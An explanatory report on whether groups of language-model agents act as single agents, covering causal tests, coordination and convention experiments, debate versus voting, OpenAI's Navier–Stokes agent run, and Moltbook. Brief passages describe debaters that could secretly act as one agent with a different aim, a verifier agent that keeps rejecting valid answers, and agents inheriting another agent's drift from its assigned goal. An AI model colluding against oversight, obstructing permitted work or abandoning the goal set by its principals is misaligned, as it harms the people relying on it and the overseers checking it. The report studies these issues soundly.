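If each instance instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose Saturday and the pair passes. List and Pettit's conditions for agency require a group to have goals and act on them. This example shows that a group whose members are all given the same goal may still fail to act on it as one agent would.

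### Why trivial goals have to be excluded

Without a further restriction, everything would be an agent. Any behavior is a best response for something that values every outcome equally, so a rock could count as a perfectly rational agent with no preferences. Drexler had made a similar point about the standard definition of rationality in economics, which even a system that never acts can satisfy.

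Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose way of making decisions differs between at least two possible settings of the rest of the model. This definition excludes the rock, but taken literally it still allows a system that changes its behavior for no reason, since an agent with no preferences has no reason not to change. A convincing case for a group agent also needs a specific goal that would rule out some of the things the group could have done.

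### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues' clearest example of a group agent is actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning. In this design, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to choose actions for which the critic predicts the most reward, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. Neither part has the goal of maximising the actual reward.

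Suppose the program controls a robot that earns a reward for finding a cup. It can go through the left door or the right door. The left door leads to the kitchen 25 percent of the time and the right door 75 percent of the time, and otherwise the robot ends up in the garage. The chance of finding a cup is 80 percent in the kitchen and 20 percent in the garage. An accurate critic predicts:

- Left door: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35
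- Right door: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

The actor chooses the right door because the critic gives it the higher number. If someone moves most of the cups to the garage, so that the chances are 20 percent in the kitchen and 80 percent in the garage, the critic's two predictions swap and the actor chooses the left door.

A single agent that wanted cups would do the same calculation and choose the same door. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of probabilities, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction and its agent's goal is the reward.

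The proof solves a puzzle from Kenton and colleagues' work. A standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence which room the robot ends up in, but the program as a whole clearly does, since the robot goes where the cups are. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent model as an alternative but gave no argument for it. The example matters for safety because someone who checked each part's goal separately could miss the goal of the whole.

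The result assumes that the critic has already learned to predict perfectly. The translation also leaves out the critic, so it covers changes to the doors and the cups but not to the critic. If someone altered the critic so that it always favored the left door, the actor would go left even when all the cups were on the right, and the one-agent model could not represent this.

### When a group agent is impossible

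Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent under these assumptions:

- The one-agent model meets the stronger version of the central condition.
- The translation keeps all the information that the group's decision depends on, so that two different situations never become the same one in the simple model.
- Each member follows a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the system.

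The proof is that if no member ever changes its rule, the members' combined response to a given situation never changes, and translating that response cannot introduce a change.

The second assumption is needed because a translation that loses information can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a shop's ordering program buys ice cream on hot days but not on mild ones, and a simple model records both kinds of day as "dry". In summer more of the dry days are hot, so the program buys ice cream on a larger share of them, and in the simple model it seems to have changed its policy.

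It is unclear whether the proposition applies to language models. Frozen weights always give the same probabilities for the same context, which looks like a fixed rule. Kenton and colleagues hold that a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, although the policy together with its training process can be. But a modeller could treat the context as part of the rule. If Maria's assistant reads a note that an airline often cancels flights and then avoids that airline, the thread follows a new rule even though the weights still follow the same one.

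MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise Kenton and colleagues' method for this kind of dependence on the modeller. They point out that it can find an agent in one version of a model and none in another version that is essentially the same. Their own measure, designed for single agents, rates the degree of goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behavior.

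### Five countries vote on pollution

To try the idea on a larger group, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's payoff is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home, for example through industry, but the benefit eventually declines, and the world total harms everyone.

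The one-agent model treats each country as a single agent with a payoff of the same form. The interventions reduced some citizens' a, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues then tested its predictions of pollution on 500 new interventions, under three voting systems:

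- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves.** Citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments makes it in their interest to be honest. The country chooses the level with the highest total payoff for its citizens.
- **Median.** The country adopts the middle vote.
- **Random dictator.** One citizen, chosen at random, decides for the whole country.

The baseline in the table ignores the intervention and always predicts the original level of pollution, or the average original level for the random dictator. The errors are totals for the five countries.

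| Voting system | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Under the first system, the countries are agents by construction, so the 95.0 percent figure is not evidence that they are agents. Adding up the citizens' payoffs gives another payoff of the same form. If two citizens have an a of 0.4 and 0.6, their country has an a of 1.0, and a tax that takes 0.1 from one of them lowers the country's a to 0.9. The one-agent model is exactly right, so the remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect learning.

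The median result is more informative, since a country was not guaranteed to behave like a single agent under that system. However, the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes the interventions have no effect. Jørgensen and colleagues did not compare the one-agent model with an ordinary statistical model without goals, which might have predicted the votes just as well.

With a random dictator, a country acts exactly as one citizen would want, but that citizen can be different each time, so no single set of preferences fits all the votes. Part of the error also comes from unpredictability, since even the baseline's error was more than three times as large as under the other systems. The result therefore does not show how much of the error is due to a lack of group agency and how much is due to chance.

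Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that favors simplicity over realism. It shows that researchers can run the test and that the test's results depend on how a group makes decisions. The simulated citizens were formulas with known preferences, so the simulation provides no evidence about groups of language models.

### How to test a group of language models

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using the test on language-model agents but have not done so. It could be used in debate, a proposed safety method in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the two debaters were in effect one agent with a different aim. The test might detect this, and the proposition about fixed rules might sometimes rule it out.

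For Maria's planner, fare checker and booking clerk, an experiment could have four steps:

1. The researchers list the decisions and outcomes that matter, such as the flight and its price. They propose a goal for the group, such as the earliest arrival for at most 300 dollars.
2. They decide in advance how to translate changes to one model into changes to the supposed single agent.
3. They change the models' instructions, information and available flights, separately and in combination, and record what the system books.
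4. They use some of the results to fit the one-agent model and test its predictions on the rest.

Lowering the budget to 250 dollars in only the planner's instructions would be a useful intervention. If the researchers translate this as a lower budget for the whole group, the one-agent model predicts that the system will stop buying 280-dollar flights. The prediction fails if the clerk still buys one because its own instructions allow 300 dollars.

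The experiment would need a lot of data because the language models' output is partly random. Four versions of the instructions for each of the three language models give 64 combinations, and 50 runs of each would make 3,200 bookings. The researchers would also need to compare the one-agent model with a model of three separate agents and with a statistical model that doesn't include goals. Otherwise, accurate predictions might show only that the system is predictable.

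Failed predictions would be hard to interpret too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their framework could allow for agents that are only roughly rational. But it describes agents whose behavior has settled, and agents that keep adjusting to one another may never settle.

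### Whether successful prediction is enough

Many philosophers would say that a group can be predicted as if it were an agent without being one. Christopher Peacocke imagined a computer on Mars that controls a brainless human body by radio. An observer could predict the body's behavior as well as any person's by attributing beliefs and goals to it, but the body is only a puppet. Interventions partially answer this objection, because someone who blocked the radio signal would soon discover the computer. But the experimenter has to think of blocking the signal, and the test covers only the interventions that its translation includes.

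*Explaining collective agency* (2025), a paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, argues that the main evidence for what a group believes or wants should be the intentions of the members who take part in its decisions. When the members are language models, researchers can read the messages they exchange and examine each model's internal activity. But if it is doubtful whether the models have intentions, this standard may be impossible to apply, whereas the causal test works whether or not they do.

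The freedom to choose a translation is a more technical weakness. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstractions of single neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to models with random weights, which could not do the task.

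Their theorem does not apply directly to groups of agents, but Jørgensen and colleagues' definition also puts almost no limits on how to translate interventions. They think suitable limits depend on the case. Fixing the translation in advance, or at least keeping it simple, would make a positive result much more convincing. So would success on interventions that were not used to fit the translation. In the voting simulation, the neural network found no translation that worked for the random dictator, but the network was small.

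Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure depends on prior assumptions about what goals and agents are. Jørgensen and colleagues' test does depend on such assumptions, including the choice of goal, standard of rationality and set of interventions, but once researchers state them, others can repeat the experiment and check the result. The conclusion has to be as specific as the assumptions, for example that the three models act as one agent with a 300-dollar budget when fares and instructions change.

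Drexler's main objection to treating a group as one agent also concerns which interventions to include. A client can speak to one member of a group without the others, or ask a rival to criticise that member's answer, and neither is possible with a single agent. A one-agent model might correctly predict how Maria's assistant responds to new fares but be unable to represent a private message to the fare checker.

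How much these objections matter depends on what the result is used for. The test is well suited to predicting whether a group of models will work around a new restriction, which an operator may want to know. Deciding whether to hold the group responsible, or whether it has interests, requires knowing more than how it will behave.

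## Laboratory experiments on groups of language models

Jørgensen and colleagues have not applied their causal test to language models, but other researchers have tested groups of models in guessing games, naming games and debates. A group agent needs a joint goal and reasonably consistent judgments, and it must maintain both over time. Most of the experiments provide evidence about only one of these three conditions.

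### A guessing game without communication

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests when a set of agents becomes more than a collection of individuals. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, see each other's numbers or find out the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

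A strategy that works for one player fails for a group of identical ones. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 153, and each agent always guesses the middle of the range that still seems possible. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 16, for sums of 250, 120, 180, 150 and 160. No whole number lies between 15 and 16, so they alternate between the two and never win. They could win if three of them guessed 16 and the other seven guessed 15, but they have no way of agreeing on who guesses which number.

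### How Riedl measured synergy

Synergy is information that the members of a group carry only jointly. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random. One choice alone gives no information about whether the two match, but both together give one bit, which is enough to answer that yes-or-no question. The opposite is redundancy, where members carry the same information, as when two agents always make the same choice.

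Riedl used several measures of how well a group's present behavior predicts its next round. The simplest is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. V describes the whole group, in this case how far its sum is from the target. Xₖ is agent k's guess, measured from an equal share of the target.

In the two-agent example, let V be whether the choices match, and suppose that a pair that matches in one round always matches in the next. The present match then predicts the next one perfectly, but neither agent's choice alone predicts it at all, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the agents instead always make the same choice and repeat it, and V is that choice, S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive score is a sign of synergy, but a negative score does not rule out synergy, because redundancy lowers the total.

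A second measure estimates how much of two agents' joint next move depends on both of their present moves together. A third measures how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and whether all three predict it better than the best two.

Scores like these tend to be too high when the data cover only a few rounds, so Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which erases any lasting roles. The other rearranges short blocks of rounds, which erases coordination that builds up over time. Riedl also compared the groups with simple programs that always guess the middle of the range. Those programs generally win only when the target divides evenly among them.

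### Three prompts for GPT-4.1

The main experiment used 600 groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third included a persona and an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and choose a number to complement theirs.

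By the simplest measure, about 3.5 percent of individual groups had significant synergy at the 5 percent level, no more than chance would produce. Riedl's evidence comes from combining the groups, whose typical score was above the shuffled level with all three prompts. The pairwise measure gave clearer results for individual groups, with significant synergy in 37 percent of them under the plain prompt, 44 percent with personas and 18 percent under the third prompt.

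The third prompt therefore produced the least pairwise synergy, but it was the only one with which three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error. It also produced the most lasting differences between agents, and only it passed a stricter version of the pairwise test that used the middle-guessing programs as the baseline. Riedl concludes that this prompt turned a collection of agents into an integrated group, but that conclusion depends on the measure used.

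Groups succeeded at similar rates under all three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that members need to share an aim while contributing different things. The evidence that the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy was borderline.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table gives the percentage of groups that found the target.

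| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and reasoning about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Groups of the smallest model mostly swung between too high and too low. When 8 had been too low and 9 too high, Qwen3 agents instead often repeated the same reasoning without settling on a number. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

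In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8 percent. At that rate, a group of three with a 50 percent chance of success would have about a 27 percent chance if it grew to 15. Higher sampling temperatures helped, presumably because random variation keeps the agents from all making the same guess.

Telling agents to reason about one another does not reliably help in other tasks either. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026), three agents delivered food, medicine and security to districts of a simulated city. The instruction sometimes improved coordination among the stronger models, but weaker models often mispredicted the other agents' moves. Llama 3.1 8B did best with this instruction, although it had done worst with a similar one in Riedl's game.

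### Why synergy is not yet agency

Two tossed coins have synergy because together they show whether they match, which neither coin shows alone. Riedl says that synergy is a property of how parts relate to a whole and does not imply sophisticated cognition. It can arise in systems as simple as a model of contagion.

The guessing game is relevant to whether a group can pursue a joint goal. With the third prompt, the agents' behavior was informative about the group's error, which they needed to reduce. But the prompt told every agent to help the group reach the target, so the goal came from Riedl. The target also stayed fixed during each game. A stronger test would change the target partway through, or give some agents false feedback and check whether the other agents compensated.

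The lasting differences between agents are some evidence of persistence, but only within one short game. The group makes no judgments that could contradict one another, so the experiment does not test consistency.

### How groups settle on a name

Agents in the naming game succeed by behaving alike, whereas Riedl's have to behave differently from one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*, ran this game with groups of 24 agents. Software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt describes its last five encounters but does not mention that it belongs to a larger group.

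All the agents in a group ran the same model, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three models with 70 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1). With each model, whole groups came to use a single letter, although the game rewarded agreement only between pairs. Groups reached agreement within 15 rounds with every model except Llama 2, which took longer. A round has as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on a letter.

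Flint Ashery and colleagues then reduced the list to Q and M. Agents with no history chose the two about equally often, yet groups favored M. Llama 3 agents at first chose Q slightly more often, 2,565 times out of 5,000, but their groups settled on M in every run.

The researchers also tested how stable an agreement was by adding "committed" agents that always used the other letter.

| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
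|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that initially agreed on Q switched to M with no outside pressure. The result for Claude is weaker evidence of bias, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time.

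The bias comes from how the models respond to their history. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent plays M and meets Q, then switches to Q and meets M. It chooses M next 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chooses Q only 45.1 percent of the time, whereas for an unbiased agent the two percentages would be equal. By the third encounter, agents choose M 56.3 percent of the time overall. M then becomes more common in successful encounters, and agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just succeeded.

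These experiments are good evidence of a limited kind of persistence. Each agent remembers only five encounters, so a convention can last long after every agent has lost any record of how it began. A stronger test would replace the agents one by one with newcomers. The game does not test for a joint goal, because each agent tries only to maximise its own points. It also does not test consistency, because a group that makes a single arbitrary choice cannot contradict itself.

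### Group size and reversed preferences

The same lead researcher, now publishing as Ariel Flint, later studied how group size affects these conventions. In an August 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Flint and colleagues used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. The agents chose between two words from one of 11 pairs associated with social bias, such as "man" and "woman".

Running thousands of live models would have been too expensive, so Flint and colleagues built a table of each model's choices. Each agent in an encounter can say either of two words, so an encounter has four possible outcomes. Agents remember up to five encounters, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible histories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups. They also ran some smaller groups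 with live models, and the results closely matched the simulations.

In simulated groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways:

- **It amplified them.** Llama and GPT-4o agents already leaned toward "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose it more often still.
- **It created them.** Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favored "African".
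- **It overturned them.** Agents that initially preferred "straight" formed groups that settled on "gay".

With Llama, the reversal appeared only in groups of six or more. Models with almost the same individual preferences could also make opposite choices in groups. Between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups chose "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. Flint and colleagues report results at four group sizes for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African". The share of groups that settled on "African" rose with group size, from 62.6 percent to 72.0, 98.1 and 100 percent. A few lucky early matches can establish either word in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the models' tendencies decide the result.

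The group size at which the result became certain was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". In two of the word pairs, however, large Llama groups sometimes failed to agree on either word.

Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, by which they mean a mismatch between a group and its members, not between a group and human values. The words served as labels in a matching game, so a group that chose "gay" had not expressed an opinion about gay people. In *More different when AI agents work together study suggests*, from City St George's, Flint says there is no reason to think that collusion, deception or cooperation are immune to size effects. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. When agents also exchanged short explanations, group bias still grew with group size, though Flint and colleagues say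 reversals need further testing in that version.

### Whether similar models merely respond alike

Each group in both naming studies consisted of copies of one model, but the copies agreed because each agent's choices became part of the other agents' contexts. Without interaction, Llama 3.1 agents would have split almost evenly between Q and M, so a tendency to respond alike cannot explain the agreement. Interaction also explains how a single committed agent could change the choice of a whole group of Llama 3 agents.

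The sceptic is largely right about which word wins. The table of 1,365 probabilities describes one model's responses to possible histories, and Flint and colleagues could build it without running a group. The table and the rule for pairing agents were enough to reproduce the groups' behavior. The collective bias is therefore a habit the individual agents share, which appears only once they have histories to respond to.

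A group can be an agent even if its behavior is predictable from its members, as List accepts for companies. But in the naming game, the agents' attempts to match their partners and their uneven responses to past encounters account for the result, so a group goal would add nothing to the explanation.

The guessing game is less open to this objection, because agents that all respond alike usually fail. Still, all the agents receive the same feedback, and Riedl thinks they coordinate by responding to it rather than by forming ties with particular partners. This would explain why three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error no better than those of the best two. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest that future work mix different models in one group, which would help to separate the effect of interaction from that of similar weights.

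### Keeping an opinion

Groups can also hold on to opinions that their members would not choose on their own. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes each agent's choice in terms of a pull toward the majority and a bias toward one of two opinions. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the study used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy and social justice.

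If agents tend strongly enough to follow the majority, a group's initial opinions can matter more than its members' individual bias. For example, every agent might slightly prefer opinion A when asked alone, but if most of the group supports B, each agent may choose B because the others do, and B remains the majority opinion.

The researchers also tested three models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the pull toward the majority was about the same or slightly stronger, while the bias tended to be weaker. They conclude that large groups are probably at least as likely as groups of 50 to settle on an opinion their members would not otherwise favor. However, Flint and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that could see the whole group's opinions stopped reaching agreement once the group exceeded a certain size. The effect of group size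 may therefore depend on the model and on what the agents can see.

These experiments bear on whether a group can keep a judgment, but they test only one pair of opinions at a time, so they would not detect the discursive dilemma. To test for consistency, researchers could ask a group about logically connected propositions, add new evidence, and check whether its answers were still consistent with one another.

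### Keeping a goal

A group of models can stray from its goal even when every member is doing its assigned job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this goal drift and gives the example of a model assigned to verify results, which may reject answers that already satisfy the task because it accepts only those beyond doubt. In Maria's travel system, a fare checker like this could keep rejecting suitable flights until they had all sold out.

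Models in a group can also pass goal drift on to one another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put recent models in charge of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, with instructions to maximise profit. The models mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often adopted its behaviour and failed to return to the goal.

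The hedge fund experiment tested individual agents, so it is only indirect evidence about groups. But models in a team routinely continue work that others began. Replacing a weak model with a stronger one may not restore the original goal if the new model reads the old transcript. A direct test would measure the whole system's goal before and after the replacement.

### Teams against one model with the same computation

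Developers often justify multi-agent systems by their better results. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring the benefit of collaboration as

Γ = performance of the team / best performance of a single agent with the same resources

A value above 1 means that working together achieved something that extra computation alone would not. This shows that the team's organisation is useful, but not that the team is an agent. A useful team can consist of programs with no goals, and a badly run company can be an agent even if its employees would do better alone.

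A team makes many more calls than one model answering once, so a fair comparison has to account for the extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues on debates among five agents. Averaged over 14 combinations of models and tests, one model answering once was right 67.0 percent of the time, the debates 71.5 percent, and a majority vote on the agents' answers before any debate 74.7 percent. The debates used more computation than the vote and were less accurate, so Γ was at most 71.5/74.7, or about 0.96.

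Even that comparison favors the debate, because the single model could have used the extra computation for more answers. For K agents and T rounds in which each agent reads the others' latest answers, the number of separate answers that would use the same number of tokens is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the length of an answer as a share of the prompt and answer combined. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 10 + 10 = 20. A two-round debate among five agents should therefore compete with a vote on 20 answers, not five.

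Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this kind of accounting to nine published studies. Teams had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could give several answers. On average, teams scored about 4 points lower than single models that used repeated answers or a matched budget.

Debate can reduce accuracy because agents persuade one another of wrong answers as well as right ones. In a simplified model, let p be the share of agents that are right, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in the next round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The change in accuracy is

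(1 − p)a − pb

If 20 percent of the wrong agents switch to the right answer in each round of debate, and 10 percent of the right agents switch to a wrong one, debate helps only while fewer than two thirds of the agents are right. A group that starts with 75 percent of its agents right falls to 72.5 percent after one round.

Discussion should help a team more when its members have different information. If every agent sees the same evidence, messages can't add to it, although they may still help the agents reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested both situations with an open model. When the agents shared the same questions, debate was 1.5 points less accurate than voting on separate answers with the same number of tokens. In a second task, Hidden Profile, each agent had only part of the evidence. Debate did better than a vote that used less computation, but worse than random guessing among the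 four options. The debating agents also did worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content, so they were not combining what they knew. These groups would not be agents by Rovane's standard, which requires members to reason from a common pool of considerations.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found a similar result on questions that require combining several facts. A single model matched or beat the teams when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which implies that a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. A team whose members pass each other summaries can therefore lose information that a single model would still have. The argument assumes that the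 single model uses its whole context perfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when it does not.

Long tasks provide the strongest case for using teams. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to a separate call. No single agent had come close to doing this. Each call processes only a little text, so the system avoids the problems that models have with very long contexts. The result is strong evidence that dividing up work can keep a long process on course, but weaker evidence of a group agent, because a program that splits up the task in advance can maintain the plan without the models ever revising it together.

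## Large groups of models at work outside the laboratory

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Earlier that year, a far larger number of agents had joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some appeared to found a religion. These groups are much bigger than those in the laboratory studies, but nobody controlled the conditions or ran a comparison group, so the evidence is limited to case reports.

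Philosophers' conditions for group agency, which require goals and reasonably consistent judgments that guide what the group does, suggest four questions to ask about each case:

- Does the group have one goal, and who set it?
- Does it keep its judgments consistent?
- Does its record outlast its members' contexts?
- Does it correct itself when a member fails?

### How OpenAI organised the Navier–Stokes run

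The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that a fluid at rest can do so when a smooth outside force sets it in motion. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

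OpenAI's staff chose the problems, which were all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few easier ones, and assigned them to groups of agents. Agents in the same group could message each other. They used an unreleased model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff asked some groups to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to disprove it.

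Staff also redirected the work. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used the company's coding tool, Codex, to combine the most useful ideas from each group into new prompts. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance. When a further-trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

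GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains.

### The mathematics team and the four questions

The winning group had one goal, but OpenAI supplied it in the prompts, just as Riedl did in the guessing game. The system as a whole had opposing goals, since some groups tried to prove what others tried to disprove. A single mathematician might also try both, so this does not rule out a larger agent. But anyone who claims there was one has to say whether it included only the winning group, all the groups, or the staff as well.

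The Lean check shows that the final proof is sound, but not whether the agents' judgments were consistent during the search. Thousands of agents could have held incompatible views about which approach would work and still produced a correct proof.

The group's record probably outlasted its members' contexts. The Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent if split equally among 10,000 agents, which is 13 times a context window of a million tokens. Unless the unreleased model has a far larger window, the agents must have relied on notes, messages or summaries to continue the work. The work also continued after the change of model, but this continuity was partly due to staff, who used Codex to pass results between groups.

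Very little is known about how the group corrected itself. A sound proof suggests that something caught the serious mistakes, but it could have been the agent that made them, another agent or a new prompt from staff. In Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), a podcast interview, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown discussed the run and multi-agent systems in general. According to the Chinese journalist 许's summary in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, Brown explained that agents can develop their own division of labour, review and hierarchy. OpenAI's announcement gives no example of one agent finding another's error.

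It also leaves out the prompts, the message logs, the agents' roles, the place where they kept shared results and the number of times staff intervened. The day after the announcement, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians who use AI agents should describe their methods in this kind of detail, as experimental scientists do.

### What a success by many agents can prove

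A large group can succeed without acting as a group at all. Suppose 10,000 instances work on a problem separately, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.993

The Navier–Stokes agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. The proof alone is not evidence that the messages mattered, because good division of labour could also explain it. If thousands of instances each checked one route for Maria, the product would probably find a cheap flight even if no instance had information about her budget or the wedding.

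Brown gave the multi-agent method less than 10 percent of the credit for the result and the rest to the strength of the model. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, Brown also thought that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not made the comparison because runs of this size are expensive.

Other evidence collected by Understanding AI suggests that extra agents mainly save time. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought the largest gain. A team of 100 was well ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up when given more time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes such diminishing returns with a formula economists use for human teams, in which N workers are N^λ times as fast as one. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. At 0.6, 1,000 agents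 would work about 63 times as fast as one, and 10,000 about 250 times as fast.

In a study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, however, teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time, and the single agent failed one task completely. If this holds more widely, teams can do things that one agent cannot, though that alone would not make them group agents.

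### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Its agents typically ran on OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model persistent files and a timer. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. The timer wakes the agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. Within days, posts about machine consciousness, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity attracted worldwide attention.

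Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out how much of this people had steered. The security company Wiz had already found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time. Li's method relies on the timer. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated

variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li scored how irregularly each agent acted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its actions by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18, which looks like a timer. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3, which looks more like a person prompting the agent at odd moments. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and those above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3 percent fell in the autonomous range and 54.8 percent in the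 human-influenced range.

Li also looked for the origins of six phenomena that had made the site famous. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. For example, many agents wrote affectionately about "my human", but the site's instructions had suggested sharing something they had helped their human with. Four accounts that apparently worked together wrote 32 percent of all comments, almost all of them on a single day.

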